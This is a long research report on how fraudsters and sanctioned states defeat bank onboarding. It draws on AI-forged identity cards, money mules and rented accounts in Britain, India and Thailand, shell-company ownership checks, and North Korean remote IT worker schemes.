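Biometric Update's account of the DHS document test mentions no AI-generated fakes. Korshunov and colleagues, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, tested AI-altered images. Because authorities restrict tampering with official documents, the researchers designed 13 imaginary cards in ten languages. They printed 362 cards with real faces and invented personal details, then photographed each one with two phones and scanned it on an office scanner. They used generative tools to replace faces or text in the images, and ran four published forgery detectors on a test set of 300 genuine and 1,085 altered images.

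When the detectors were set to a false positive rate of 10% on a separate set of images, their false negative rate on the test set was close to 50%. The paper defines a genuine card as the "positive", so detectors tuned to let through about a tenth of altered cards rejected nearly half of the genuine ones. Under the more usual definition, in which the forgery is the positive, the detectors would have missed nearly half of the forgeries while wrongly flagging a tenth of genuine cards. A bank could not rely on detectors with either set of error rates, though they did better than random guessing, which would have produced a false negative rate of 90%.

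The result is limited evidence about banks. The detectors were general-purpose tools not trained on identity cards, and commercial products may do better. The researchers also wanted the test to be difficult because they were building a benchmark. But fake identity cards also proved hard to detect in a 2025 academic competition, according to Biometric Update.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a research survey, argues that generative AI has let people with little technical expertise produce convincing fake documents. One of its examples is Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group that reportedly used AI in 2025 to forge South Korean military identity cards. The cards were bait in emails to defence workers, so they had to fool the recipients, not a bank's software.

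In a November alert, FinCEN (2024) reported that since 2023 it had received more suspicious activity reports from financial firms describing suspected deepfakes, often altered or invented identity documents. Some criminals had opened accounts with identities that the firms suspected were AI-made, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, including cheque fraud, loan fraud and online scams.

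According to FinCEN, firms often detected the false documents when they reviewed a customer's account-opening papers. Some did so because of suspicious activity, such as a rapid series of payments from a new account or transfers abroad as soon as money arrived. In those cases the identity check had failed, and transaction monitoring at least partly made up for it. FinCEN's alert doesn't give the number of accounts involved. A bank may also wrongly suspect AI when the forger used ordinary editing software, but the choice of tool hardly matters for judging whether onboarding stops impostors.

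International bodies have issued similar warnings. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* is a forward-looking study meant to make governments and firms aware of the risks. In *FATF Publications* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Law passed the warning on to the dealers it regulates. These documents show what regulators now expect, but they don't measure how often the checks fail.

### Stronger checks

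FinCEN recommends multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code in addition to a password, and live checks in which the customer has to respond by audio or video. It concedes that criminals may be able to generate the responses, but says that inconsistencies in the responses may give them away. The DHS results offer some support for live checks, since half of the active liveness systems met the security threshold, compared with only one in 12 of the passive ones. But the test included so few systems that the difference could also reflect which vendors entered.

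An identity check at a branch doesn't rely on a camera, so fraudsters can't use generated video or substitute a file. They also have to appear in person, which limits how many accounts one person can open in a day and rules out anyone in another country. But staff still have to judge whether an ID card is genuine, usually by eye. FinCEN warned in April 2024 about criminals using counterfeit US passport cards at financial institutions.

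Governments could also verify people's identities online. The American government's service, Login.gov, uses a three-step check without biometrics. It is used for government websites, not for opening bank accounts. GAO earlier found that Login.gov fell short of the federal guidelines on digital identity, and reports that the General Services Administration, which runs it, has since taken steps to offer remote checks that comply. GAO's statement gives no error rates, so we can't tell from it whether Login.gov stops more impostors than a commercial check does.

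Passport chips offer the clearest improvement in principle. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and portrait, with a digital signature from the issuing state. A phone can read the chip, and software can check the signature. A forger without the state's secret key can't produce a valid signature for altered details, however good their image tools are. The selfie match then compares the applicant with the portrait the state supplied, so a thief can't substitute their own photo and would have to resemble the victim or defeat the liveness check.

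Nobody seems to have published error rates for chip reading or branch visits that are comparable to the DHS results. The case for them rests mainly on how they work, and for the chip that case is strong. But many people don't have a passport, and American driving licences generally have no such chip. A firm that wants those customers has to offer them another way to prove their identity, and if a photograph of a licence is enough, an impostor can claim not to have a passport.

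## Money mules and rented accounts

Even a bank whose identity checks never failed would open accounts for money mules, because mules apply with their own passports and can answer every question about identity truthfully. The same is true of people who plan to rent out their accounts the following week.

The bank still does not know who will direct the payments. Some mules keep control of the account and forward money when told to. Others hand over the card, the password and often the phone number that receives the bank's codes, and the fraudster then operates the account directly. Banks are more likely to notice a handover, because a new device or location may appear on the account, whereas the login looks the same as before when the holder makes the payments.

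A mule, unlike a synthetic identity, is a real person whom investigators can question and prosecute. But the mule may know the controller only as a contact on a messaging app.

### Knowing, deceived and coerced mules

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to find and interview mules. The resulting report, *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), sorts them by how much they know, using a scale from the FBI. "Complicit" mules knowingly let criminal money through their accounts. "Witting" mules suspect something, or ignore obvious warning signs, and carry on. "Unwitting" mules don't know they are doing anything illegal. *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses only two groups, knowing and unknowing.

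Coerced mules do not fit on either scale, because a person under threat may know exactly where the money comes from. The Ipsos team also interviewed police officers, bank staff and support workers, who described threats of violence and blackmail with personal images. The threats typically came from a friend, relative or partner. Of the 208 people who completed the team's survey, 18% said they had moved money in the past five years because somebody made them.

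A mule can also move from one group to another. Someone who takes what looks like an ordinary job may start to have doubts, and the researchers found that recruiters respond to hesitation by switching from persuasion to threats. The bank has the same customer, with the same passport, throughout.

The professionals disagreed about whether to treat mules as offenders. Support workers considered people victims if they had not known that the activity was illegal, even if they had profited from it. Police and banks looked more closely at what each person understood. One police interviewee described a mule as both: "Technically you're an offender, but you're also a victim as well." Mules' knowledge also matters for prevention, because the threat of prosecution can only deter people who realise that they are committing a crime.

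A bank can learn little about this at onboarding. A complicit mule will lie about what the account is for, while a deceived one will sincerely give a false answer, such as that it is for a salary. Many future mules have nothing to hide when they apply, because no recruiter has approached them yet.

### How people are drawn in

The Home Office study is one of the first in Britain to question mules directly, and it shows how hard they are to reach. The researchers made 159 initial contacts and interviewed nine people, seven women and two men aged 24 to 40, all of whom had been unwitting mules. They also surveyed 208 people who had said, in answer to hypothetical questions, that they would be willing to move money for someone. Of these, 99 had already done so, and they described 251 separate activities in total. The sample does not represent British mules in general, and nobody knows what a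 representative sample would look like.

Recruiters mostly seem to be people the mule trusts. In 80% of the 251 activities, the request came from a friend, relative or romantic partner, and in 6% it came from a complete stranger. But these categories included people the respondent knew only online, so a fraudster who faked an online romance would be counted as a partner. The 80% is therefore better evidence that recruiters build trust before they ask than that mules are usually recruited by real friends, relatives or partners.

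Requests came by email in 29% of cases, by text or messaging app in 24%, and by word of mouth in 18%. Online advertisements, direct messages on social media and public posts each accounted for 8% or 9%. These figures surprised some of the professionals, who had thought social media was the main route. They may have been thinking of teenagers, and the study interviewed nobody under 18.

Several of the interviewees believed they had found work. One was interviewed and received a formal offer letter. Another looked up the employer and found a convincing website, which the recruiters had copied from a real company. A third, hired as a "contractor", researched how contractors are usually paid but never checked whether the company existed. The checks these people made did not establish whether the job was genuine, and if a bank had asked about the source of their income, they would have given a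 plausible account of a new job.

Others thought they were helping someone out. Recruiters typically said they were having trouble with their own bank account and needed to borrow someone else's for a transfer. One woman made a single transfer for a colleague and turned down payment because she considered it a favour. Another interviewee's abusive partner had secretly blocked her contacts so that she believed her friends had cut her off. "So, I only had him," she said, and did not question the transfers he asked for.

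Nearly everyone the team spoke to said that money troubles and loneliness make recruitment easier. In the survey, 51% of the mules reported severe financial stress at the time or within the previous five years, compared with 34% of people who were willing to move money but had not done so. The figures for isolation or loneliness were 58% and 47%. The gaps were wider for having been a victim of fraud (60% against 38%) or of other crimes (37% against 14%). The fraud comparison is hard to interpret because some respondents may have counted the muling itself as the fraud.

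Many people also don't know that lending out an account is a crime. One scenario in a separate Ipsos poll of 2,233 people aged 16 to 75 involved a woman giving an organisation access to her bank account in return for a payment and commission, which is effectively account renting. Only 37% said this was illegal, while 36% thought it was legal. Only 18% of respondents, and 12% of those aged 16 to 24, recognised all three of the poll's mule scenarios as crimes.

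Renting out accounts seems common among people who are open to muling at all. In the survey, 21% of respondents had given someone access to an online bank or financial account in exchange for payment within five years, and 21% had done the same with a credit or debit card. None of the nine interviewees had knowingly rented out an account, so the study provides little information about how these arrangements work or why people agree to them.

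The mules' involvement typically lasted less than a month, and 36% of the activities happened only once. It ended in some cases because the bank closed the account and in others because the recruiter stopped writing. A controller who uses each account for a few weeks needs a steady supply of new ones, but has usually stopped using an account by the time the bank reacts.

### What one bank saw when the money left

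Interviews show why people let criminals use their accounts, but not what then happens to the money. The best published evidence on that is *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It examines £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules at one bank, Lloyds, between June 17 and August 11, 2024. The study covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. British victims lost more than £450 million to this type of fraud in 2024.

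About 60% of the mule accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. The bank had onboarded these customers long before it identified their accounts as mule accounts. Better checks on new applicants would not affect these accounts unless the bank also repeated the checks on existing customers, and most of those customers would pass again.

New accounts are probably heavily over-represented among mule accounts at traditional banks, although Westmore and Owen conclude that criminals there prefer established accounts, whose activity looks more normal. Most current accounts at an old high-street bank have probably been open for more than five years, so if criminals picked accounts at random, far more than 20% of the mule accounts should have been that old. The age figures still show that a large share of mules were ordinary customers before they were mules.

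Nearly 28% of the money that came into the accounts left within 15 minutes, and a further 25% left within an hour. About a third left later the same day, and less than 15% remained after 24 hours. Many victims take longer than an hour to realise they have been deceived, let alone to persuade their bank to contact the receiving bank.

More than half of the money left through Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant bank transfers:

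| How the money left | Share of value | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments | 57% | £4.06 million in 7,631 payments, averaging £532 |
| Card payments | 18% | £1.33 million in 12,336 payments, averaging £107 |
| Inter-account transfers | 11% | |
| Cash withdrawals | 10% | At cash machines and branches |
| Other | 4% | |

One firm received 20% of the Faster Payments total, and three firms together received 38%. All three offer banking or money transfers through apps and websites. The 20% comes to about £800,000, or about 11% of the £7.2 million that left the accounts. Westmore and Owen do not say what share of Lloyds customers' ordinary transfers goes to the same firm, and a popular digital bank would receive a good deal of any group's money.

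Other evidence does indicate that newer firms receive more than their share of fraudulent payments. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator found that a group of smaller payment firms handled just over 8% of Faster Payments in 2023 but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. Part of that gap exists because the regulator selected these firms for being among the largest recipients of fraud. Several experts whom Westmore and Owen interviewed blamed weak onboarding at digital firms that were trying to grow fast.

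The card payments are more varied. Many were for food, drink and taxis, which suggests that some mules spend part of the money on themselves. By value, the biggest recipient was a company that sends money abroad, and a crypto exchange came third. Card purchases at large crypto exchanges came to only £54,049, less than 1% of the total. More of the money may have reached crypto later through accounts at other firms, which Lloyds could not see.

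All of this comes from one bank, Lloyds, which also funded the study and decided which accounts counted as mules. Westmore and Owen acknowledge the risk of bias and call their analysis a starting point. The study reflects badly on digital firms that compete with Lloyds, though the regulator's figures make that finding more credible. The choice of accounts would worry me more if the aim were to count mules, but it does affect the timings. Banks more easily notice an account that empties in ten minutes than one that empties over ten days, so known mules may be faster than the rest.

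### What the British counts measure

Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 cases of muling in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57% of the cases, and people under 21 for 17%. Cifas files muling under "misuse of facility", meaning the genuine holder misused the account, so the bank knew who its customer was. Muling makes up 30% of the cases in that category.

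The 69% rise implies roughly 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. But according to the FCA, which also cites Cifas, firms reported more than 39,000 accounts linked to mule activity in 2022. Even at the pace of early 2026, the annual total would be about 26,000. The difference seems more likely to come from different definitions, or from a change in what firms recorded, than from muling falling by more than half and then beginning to recover. If firms did change what they recorded, that may also explain part of the 69% rise.

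A later FCA review found that firms had closed 238,396 suspected mule accounts in 2025, according to a headline on *GI-TOC report mapping the landscape of the global scam centre phenomenon*, a page on AMLP Forum's industry website. If that is right, firms close many more accounts on suspicion than they record as muling with Cifas. Some of those customers will have been innocent. For comparison, police identified 10,759 mules in a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol.

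Like Cifas's counts of identity fraud, these figures leave out undetected cases, so they do not measure how often onboarding stops mules.

The FCA's 2023 review of banks, payment firms and electronic money firms, both established and new, explains some of the ways these firms miss money mules. Some ran relatively few checks at onboarding and relied on monitoring customers' behaviour afterwards. Some did not ask about salary or turnover, so they had less to compare later payments with. Others accepted several customers who used the same device or gave the same address without finding out why. The FCA calls a shared device a typical sign that customers have sold their account details to a "mule herder", who now controls the accounts.

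If several accounts are used on the same device, one person may control them all, which identity documents cannot show. A shared device isn't proof, since families share tablets. But a bank that collects device information has some chance of spotting a group of rented accounts, even when every account holder is genuine.

The review also found problems after onboarding. Some firms monitored only the money going out of accounts, so they were likely to notice a mule only after the funds had gone. Some alerts failed to go off. Some staff closed alerts on clearly suspicious activity without filing a suspicious activity report. Some firms were slow to record mules in the shared database, which gave the mules time to open accounts elsewhere. The FCA does not say how many firms had each problem.

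### Rented accounts in India

Police in India describe something closer to an organised rental trade. The Hitavada's *Mule account racket Rs 100 crore trail leads to global online fraud* (2026) reports that police in Nagpur traced more than 1 billion rupees of suspected fraud money through 104 rented accounts, an average of nearly 10 million rupees each. Rediff's *How Mumbai Police Uncovered A Cyber Fraud Network* (2026) reports that in November, police in Mumbai arrested a man who had allegedly recruited people to open accounts and sent their bank cards and documents to an accomplice in Goa. They seized papers relating to 48 accounts. Both cases rest on police allegations, not court findings.

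In June 2025 India's federal investigative agency, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), said it had found 850,000 mule accounts in just over 700 bank branches, or about 1,200 per branch. This is weaker evidence of account renting than it appears, because the holders were not necessarily real customers. The Week's *Over 8.5 lakh mule accounts in 700 bank branches* (2025) reports that criminals had opened the accounts with fake IDs. According to The Tribune's *Over 8 lakh mule accounts unearthed in 700 banks*, the CBI said the branches had not properly applied KYC rules or assessed the risk. The accounts are therefore evidence of what happens when branches skip the checks or do them badly, but they can't show how a thorough check would have fared.

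Bank employees may have been involved in some cases. In July 2025, police in the city of Surat arrested eight current or former employees of RBL Bank for allegedly helping to find mule accounts in return for money. The finance ministry confirmed the arrests in a written reply to parliament, which TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* (2026) reproduces. The member of parliament who asked the question also asked how many mule accounts each bank had found and frozen over three years, but the reply included no numbers.

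India's interior ministry publishes a national count of mule accounts, taken from a registry launched in 2024 through which banks and the authorities share details of suspected cybercriminals. The registry had flagged 2.47 million mule accounts by December 2025, according to ThePrint's *Special I4C registry led to blocking of Rs 8,031 cr cyber fraud* (2025), and more than 2.7 million by March 2026, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). These totals probably combine rented accounts with accounts that criminals opened under false names or took from deceived holders. Between the two dates, the authorities were still adding tens of thousands of accounts a month.

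Criminals also move Indian accounts abroad. The Week's *New cyber scam warning* (2026) describes a case from *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (2026), a study by the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), a regional body that works alongside FATF. An international syndicate allegedly used fake recruitment to obtain Indian bank accounts, debit cards and registered SIM cards, then supplied them to handlers in the Philippines. Job applicants expect to show identity documents and open a salary account, so these applicants had little reason to be suspicious.

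Fraud specialists elsewhere report similar cases. Incognia found that 64% of financial institutions had confirmed or only suspected cases of mules handing accounts to operators in other countries, according to The Paypers' *Incognia flags rise in cross-border mule account fraud*. Incognia sells fraud detection, so it benefits when institutions worry about fraud. But the method it describes matches the Indian cases. In both, the recruit passes the standard identity checks, so the foreign operator doesn't need to fake anything.

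### Southeast Asia, and what face scans changed

Southeast Asia's large online scam operations, some of which run on forced labour, need accounts to collect victims' money. A Singapore court jailed a man linked to a syndicate that had "harvested" 70 bank accounts along with their online banking logins, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Jail for man linked to crime syndicate that controlled 70 bank accounts*. The man had fallen heavily into debt to unlicensed moneylenders before someone referred him to a member of the syndicate.

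The fullest account of the trade is the *Mekong Risk Monitor* (2026) from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), which describes people in Thailand who openly sell their accounts or rent them out, sometimes by the day. It also describes deception much like that in the British interviews. In one case, recruiters tricked 54 migrant workers from Myanmar into opening accounts, and more than 2 billion baht, about $63 million, passed through them. A charity worker in Bangkok told GI-TOC that brokers look for newly homeless people, take them to a bank to open accounts, and keep the cards.

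The Thai authorities seized more than 2 million suspected mule accounts between June 2024 and February 2025. These belonged to a little over 150,000 people, or about 13 accounts each. GI-TOC reports that recruiters have told people to open as many as five or six, so the average suggests that the authorities also seized accounts that criminals had never used. This fits Thailand's policy at the time, which was to freeze every account belonging to anyone on a blacklist. By November 2025 the authorities had frozen more than 3.3 million accounts, and thousands of people and small businesses had their accounts frozen by mistake. Thailand has since narrowed the policy to suspicious transactions.

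Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) gives a more recent government figure, for October 2025 to June 2026. It is much lower than the earlier figures, but it counts closed accounts rather than frozen ones, so the difference does not show that muling has declined.

Thailand has also tried to make sure that the holder is still the one using the account. In March 2023 the central bank and the bankers' association began requiring a face scan for larger mobile transfers. This should be a serious obstacle to renting, because a fraudster in another country who has the password still needs the holder's face for each large transfer.

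Some criminal groups responded by confining the account holders in what Thais call "mule stables". Captors make the holders scan their faces so that transfers can go through, and reportedly beat those who resist. When the accounts are no longer useful, the captors release the holders or sell them to other gangs. A 20-year-old woman arrested over a fraud said she had first opened accounts for a fee. Traffickers then took her to Cambodia, where she had to scan her face on banking apps every day.

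In February 2025, investigators found that, over more than two years, one network had taken 50 Thai villagers across the Cambodian border for face scans. Another case, in southern Thailand in January 2026, involved more than 100 people. Most were elderly or disabled and believed they were going abroad to work as cleaners.

In these cases the face scan worked as designed, since the right person was in front of the camera. It could not detect that they were being forced. A bank could add questions or a live video call, but a captor can tell a prisoner what to say, and someone who willingly rents out their account can give false answers without coaching.

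The scans have probably still made renting harder. A group that has to transport, house and guard account holders has much higher costs than one that buys passwords, and is more likely to be discovered. GI-TOC doesn't estimate how many people criminals hold in this way, or how much less money they move because of the rule. The cases it describes involve dozens of people, or about a hundred, whereas the authorities seized accounts from more than 150,000. Most Thai mules are therefore probably still at home, having sold or lent an account that the bank opened for them properly.

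## Shell companies and North Korea's remote workers

Receiving $2 million would draw attention to a student's account, but it would make a consulting firm look successful. People who expect banks to refuse them, and who want to move more money than a mule plausibly could, therefore have a reason to apply through a company. The company need not do any business. The law still treats it as a separate person that can own property and hold a bank account. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) puts the price of setting up such a shell company online at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and the time at a few days.

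### Two things to verify

If a bank doesn't know a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, the company's account is anonymous in practice. Investigators can trace a payment to the company, but they find nobody to question.

To prevent this, the bank has to establish both that the person presented as the owner is who they claim to be and that this person owns the company. It can check the first with a passport, as it would for any customer. Findley and colleagues stress the second because shell companies commonly have nominees, professional stand-ins who act as directors or secretaries, sometimes for hundreds of companies. Nominees may not know what those companies do or who owns them, and a bank can correctly verify a nominee's passport and still not know who controls the account.

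Ownership is harder to prove than identity because states issue passports but don't certify that a shareholder isn't taking orders from somebody else. American law therefore requires less proof of ownership. Under FinCEN's 2016 rule, a bank must identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company, plus one person who runs it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can generally take the customer's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt it.

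### How 5,000 banks answered an email

Findley and colleagues tested whether banks look harder at companies that seem risky, as FATF's standards require. They legally formed a dozen companies in places with different reputations. Australia and New Zealand were the harmless baseline. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented the risk of tax evasion, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh the risk of corruption, and Pakistan the risk of terrorist financing. The rest were in Britain, Delaware and California. In Pakistan they set up a trust, but two years later they were still trying to form a company.

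The researchers then collected email addresses for about 5,000 banks on the list kept by SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international payments. They wrote to each bank about three times, three months apart, sending 15,563 emails in all. In each email, they requested a corporate account that could send and receive international transfers and asked which documents the bank would need. They randomly chose which company each email came from and whether its turnover was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Half of the emails contained extra wording, such as a statement that the owner would not reveal his identity or a mention of the penalties for breaking the rules.

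Banks sent 3,532 replies, a response rate of 22.7%. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the bank offered an account but required proof of the beneficial owner's identity, and as non-compliant if it offered an account and did not ask for that proof even after repeated follow-up.

Most of the risk signals made little difference, but banks both refused and ignored Pakistani entities and customers who demanded secrecy more often. The banks still willing to deal with these customers did not check them more closely. Banks asked companies from the two tax havens for the owner's identity less often than they asked the baseline companies. Turnover had no significant effect, even though the largest figure was 60 times the smallest. The 116 scholars of international political economy whom the researchers asked to predict the results expected far larger effects.

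Findley, Nielson and Sharman's conclusions became milder before publication. In the 2021 draft, they called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract of the published article, reproduced in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward", with small effects. In *Banking bad?*, a 2024 summary of the article, they write that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk companies, if they did so at all. They suggest that banks fall into routines. Staff follow manuals and send standard replies, and it is easier to write "obtain a passport copy" into a manual than a judgement about who really owns a company.

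Press coverage of the draft was harsher than its findings justified. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), opens with the claim that banks "turn a blind eye" and accept customers who may be high-risk. But at the stage reported, the researchers had only asked by email what opening an account would require, and no bank had opened one. An employee who answers such an email may pass the application on to colleagues who ask many more questions.

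Most banks did not reply, which is also hard to interpret. The researchers had sent the banks a harmless question before the experiment, and about 75% did not reply to that either. Most of the silent banks probably ignore emails from strangers, whatever the risk. Some were probably screening, since silence was more common for every riskier country than for Australia and New Zealand. The researchers also told the truth throughout, using their real names and turnover figures from their own projects, so a bank that looked them up would have found academics.

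A bank can ignore differences in risk and still make things hard for hidden owners, if it demands the owner's passport from every company. Another figure from the 2021 draft matters more for the question of who controls an account. In about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the bank did not specify that these had to be the owner's, and seemed willing to accept those of the representative who had written to it. This fell short of the rules because the bank would have verified a person without verifying that person's link to the company.

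The researchers also wrote to about 7,000 firms that set up companies for clients and help them get bank accounts. These firms were even less sensitive to risk than the banks.

### The American ownership register

A register of company owners could give investigators an independent way to check who is behind a company. The United States began to build one under the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting American companies and American owners. On August 11, 2026, the Treasury Department announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already filed. The new rule took effect on August 14, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates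 BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (2026).

Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. But a company formed in an American state, such as Delaware, is exempt even if its owner lives abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden "without compromising our national security".

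The loss matters less to banks than to investigators. Companies would have supplied the register's entries themselves, so a dishonest owner could have given FinCEN and the bank the same false information. Banks must also still ask corporate customers about their owners under the separate 2016 rule. Investigators, however, can no longer search one place for every American company that a suspect has admitted to owning. They have to ask banks or state registries one at a time, and must first know which ones to ask.

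### A government that banks have to refuse

The North Korean government is probably the closest existing example of a capable and persistent controller that almost all banks would have to turn away, as they would an AI agent that applied honestly. American sanctions generally prohibit people and firms in the United States from dealing with the North Korean entities on the Treasury's list. Foreign banks that knowingly handle significant business for those entities risk losing the accounts they use to make dollar payments. United Nations sanctions also apply.

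North Korea nonetheless earns American salaries by sending information technology (IT) workers abroad, many to China or Russia, to apply for remote jobs under other people's names. An employer that hires one sends a work laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it switched on and connected so that the worker can operate it from abroad. Investigators call a home with many such machines a "laptop farm". The employer believes the worker is in the United States and pays wages into an account the worker supplied. Most of the money goes to the North Korean state.

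The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (2026) puts the schemes' revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024. The Treasury did not explain how it reached that figure, but it is consistent with the "hundreds of millions of dollars" a year that the FBI and other agencies have cited since 2022.

The four court cases below show in more detail how individual schemes worked. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes the largest. Its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) covers two others, which prosecutors brought separately. The fourth is an indictment that prosecutors in Ohio announced in October 2026. Its figures are allegations and come from Greig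 (2026), *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record.

| Case | Period | Employers deceived | Wages earned | Paid to American helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021 to October 2024 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, among six people |
| Erick Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | $89,000 to Prince |
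| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | $15,100 |
| Ohio indictment (alleged) | 2019 to 2026 | About 70 | More than $3 million | |

The four totals add up to a little over $9 million across seven years, about 1% of what the Treasury estimates the schemes earned in 2024 alone. Prosecutors have brought other cases, so the true share is higher, but they have evidently reached only a small part of the schemes.

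The earnings per employer are low for IT work, ranging from about $15,000 in Prince's case to a little over $60,000 in Knoot's, although the American government says that some workers have earned up to $300,000 a year. Many of the jobs must have been small contracts or ended within months. Some employers may have become suspicious or been unhappy with the work, but the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

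### Borrowed names and paid helpers

Fortune (2026) reports that some of the American identities used in these schemes are stolen and others are rented. In the Wang case, the conspirators took people's details from background-check databases and attached them to forged documents, and prosecutors counted more than 80 victims. In other schemes, Americans willingly rent out their identities and may also attend interviews, accept laptops or give urine samples for an employer's drug test, in return for a cut of the salary. Investigators told Fortune that the two categories can be hard to tell apart because some participants later claim their identities were stolen.

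Supplying stolen identities to remote workers has become a business. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* (February 2026) describes a man in Kyiv who ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent them. He managed as many as 871 identities, and his clients found work at 40 American companies. He also paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to house his clients' computers.

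The helpers' work was mostly simple. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home, took in machines, installed remote-access software and filled out identity forms, according to Fortune (2025). She charged the North Koreans $176,850 in a scheme that the authorities called one of the largest of its kind. The helpers in the Wang case received about 14% of the wages, Prince about 9% and Knoot about 6%. These men faced long prison sentences for a small share of the money, and Kejia Wang got nine years.

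Some helpers knew whom they were working for. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. Others may not have known. According to the FBI, recruiters usually claim to be Chinese or other East Asians who need a temporary American presence, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They look for Americans "facing financial stress" and offer them small freelance jobs, such as hosting a laptop. British mules described much the same approach.

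### Whose account received the pay

North Korea needed accounts to receive the workers' wages. In the Wang case, the two men set up shell companies, and accounts for them, to make the workers appear to be affiliated with legitimate American businesses. The companies had no employees and did no business. The deceived employers paid millions of dollars into the accounts, and much of that money went to conspirators overseas.

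If the two men opened these accounts in their own names, they may well have answered every question about ownership truthfully, since they were real Americans who had created the companies. Their answers would have passed a bank's checks on their identities and their link to the companies, and would also have met the requirements of FinCEN's abandoned register. Ownership checks are designed to find an owner who hides behind a stand-in. They work less well when the stand-in really owns the company and does what someone abroad has paid for. The bank would have had to notice that the companies did nothing, which ownership checks don't cover.

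The regular incoming payments would have looked legitimate too, because many of the employers were Fortune 500 companies.

Other workers used different kinds of intermediary. The man in Kyiv gave his clients access to the American financial system through money transmitters, so they did not have to open an account at an American bank in person. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, a July 2026 warning from several governments published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), notes that workers often give employers a third party's bank account and ask that person to forward the money abroad. In March 2026 the Treasury sanctioned an associate of Kim Se Un who, it said, "likely" lets Kim use his identity to open bank accounts. Kim was already under American sanctions for procuring goods for North Korea's nuclear programme. The Treasury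 also sanctioned the head of a Vietnamese company who had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years.

Banks' monitoring did catch some of these accounts. In July 2025, IC3 (2025) advised employers to watch for staff who often change their bank details "due to banks closing accounts of concern". The advice also shows that workers who lose one account often have another to give their employer.

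### How investigators found the schemes

The Justice Department has said more about how it shut down these schemes than about how it first heard of them. When it announced the sentences in the Wang, Prince and Knoot cases, it didn't say what led investigators to the helpers. But it credits the private sector with a central part in its most recent operation, so some leads probably came from employers or technology companies.

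Agents then searched the places where the computers were kept. Knoot's part in his scheme ended on August 8, 2023, when the FBI searched his home in Nashville. In October 2024 agents searched eight locations in three states in the Wang investigation and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. According to Greig, agents raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states in 2025, and more than 40 homes in Texas over five days in September 2026. The Justice Department (2026) announced in October that the Texas searches and related actions had led to the seizure of about 187 devices, two arrests and an indictment. In May 2024 the department also seized the website that rented out identities and redirected its visitors to the FBI. Polish authorities arrested the man who ran it and extradited him to the United States that December.

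The schemes in the table ran for one to seven years before investigators stopped them, and undetected schemes may be running for longer. Most of the money was gone when investigators stopped the known schemes. When the Justice Department announced charges in the Wang case in June 2025, investigators had seized 29 accounts used to launder the wages, but these held only tens of thousands of dollars.

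The people directing the schemes have mostly avoided arrest. Eight others charged with the Wangs are still at large, despite a reward of up to $5 million, as are the two North Koreans charged with Prince. American authorities have little hope of arresting anyone in Pyongyang or Shenyang, so they have used sanctions against people abroad. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* names eight individuals and two entities that handled money from IT workers and from hacking. Inside the United States, however, investigators could search homes and make arrests.

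North Korea could not open these accounts or take these jobs in its own name. It needed people inside the system who were willing, or at least careless, and it found enough of them to deceive hundreds of employers. These helpers had real names and street addresses and kept much of the equipment in their homes, which gave the FBI a way to investigate. The investigations have worked better against the helpers than against the controller, who loses some laptops and a few accounts and can recruit again.

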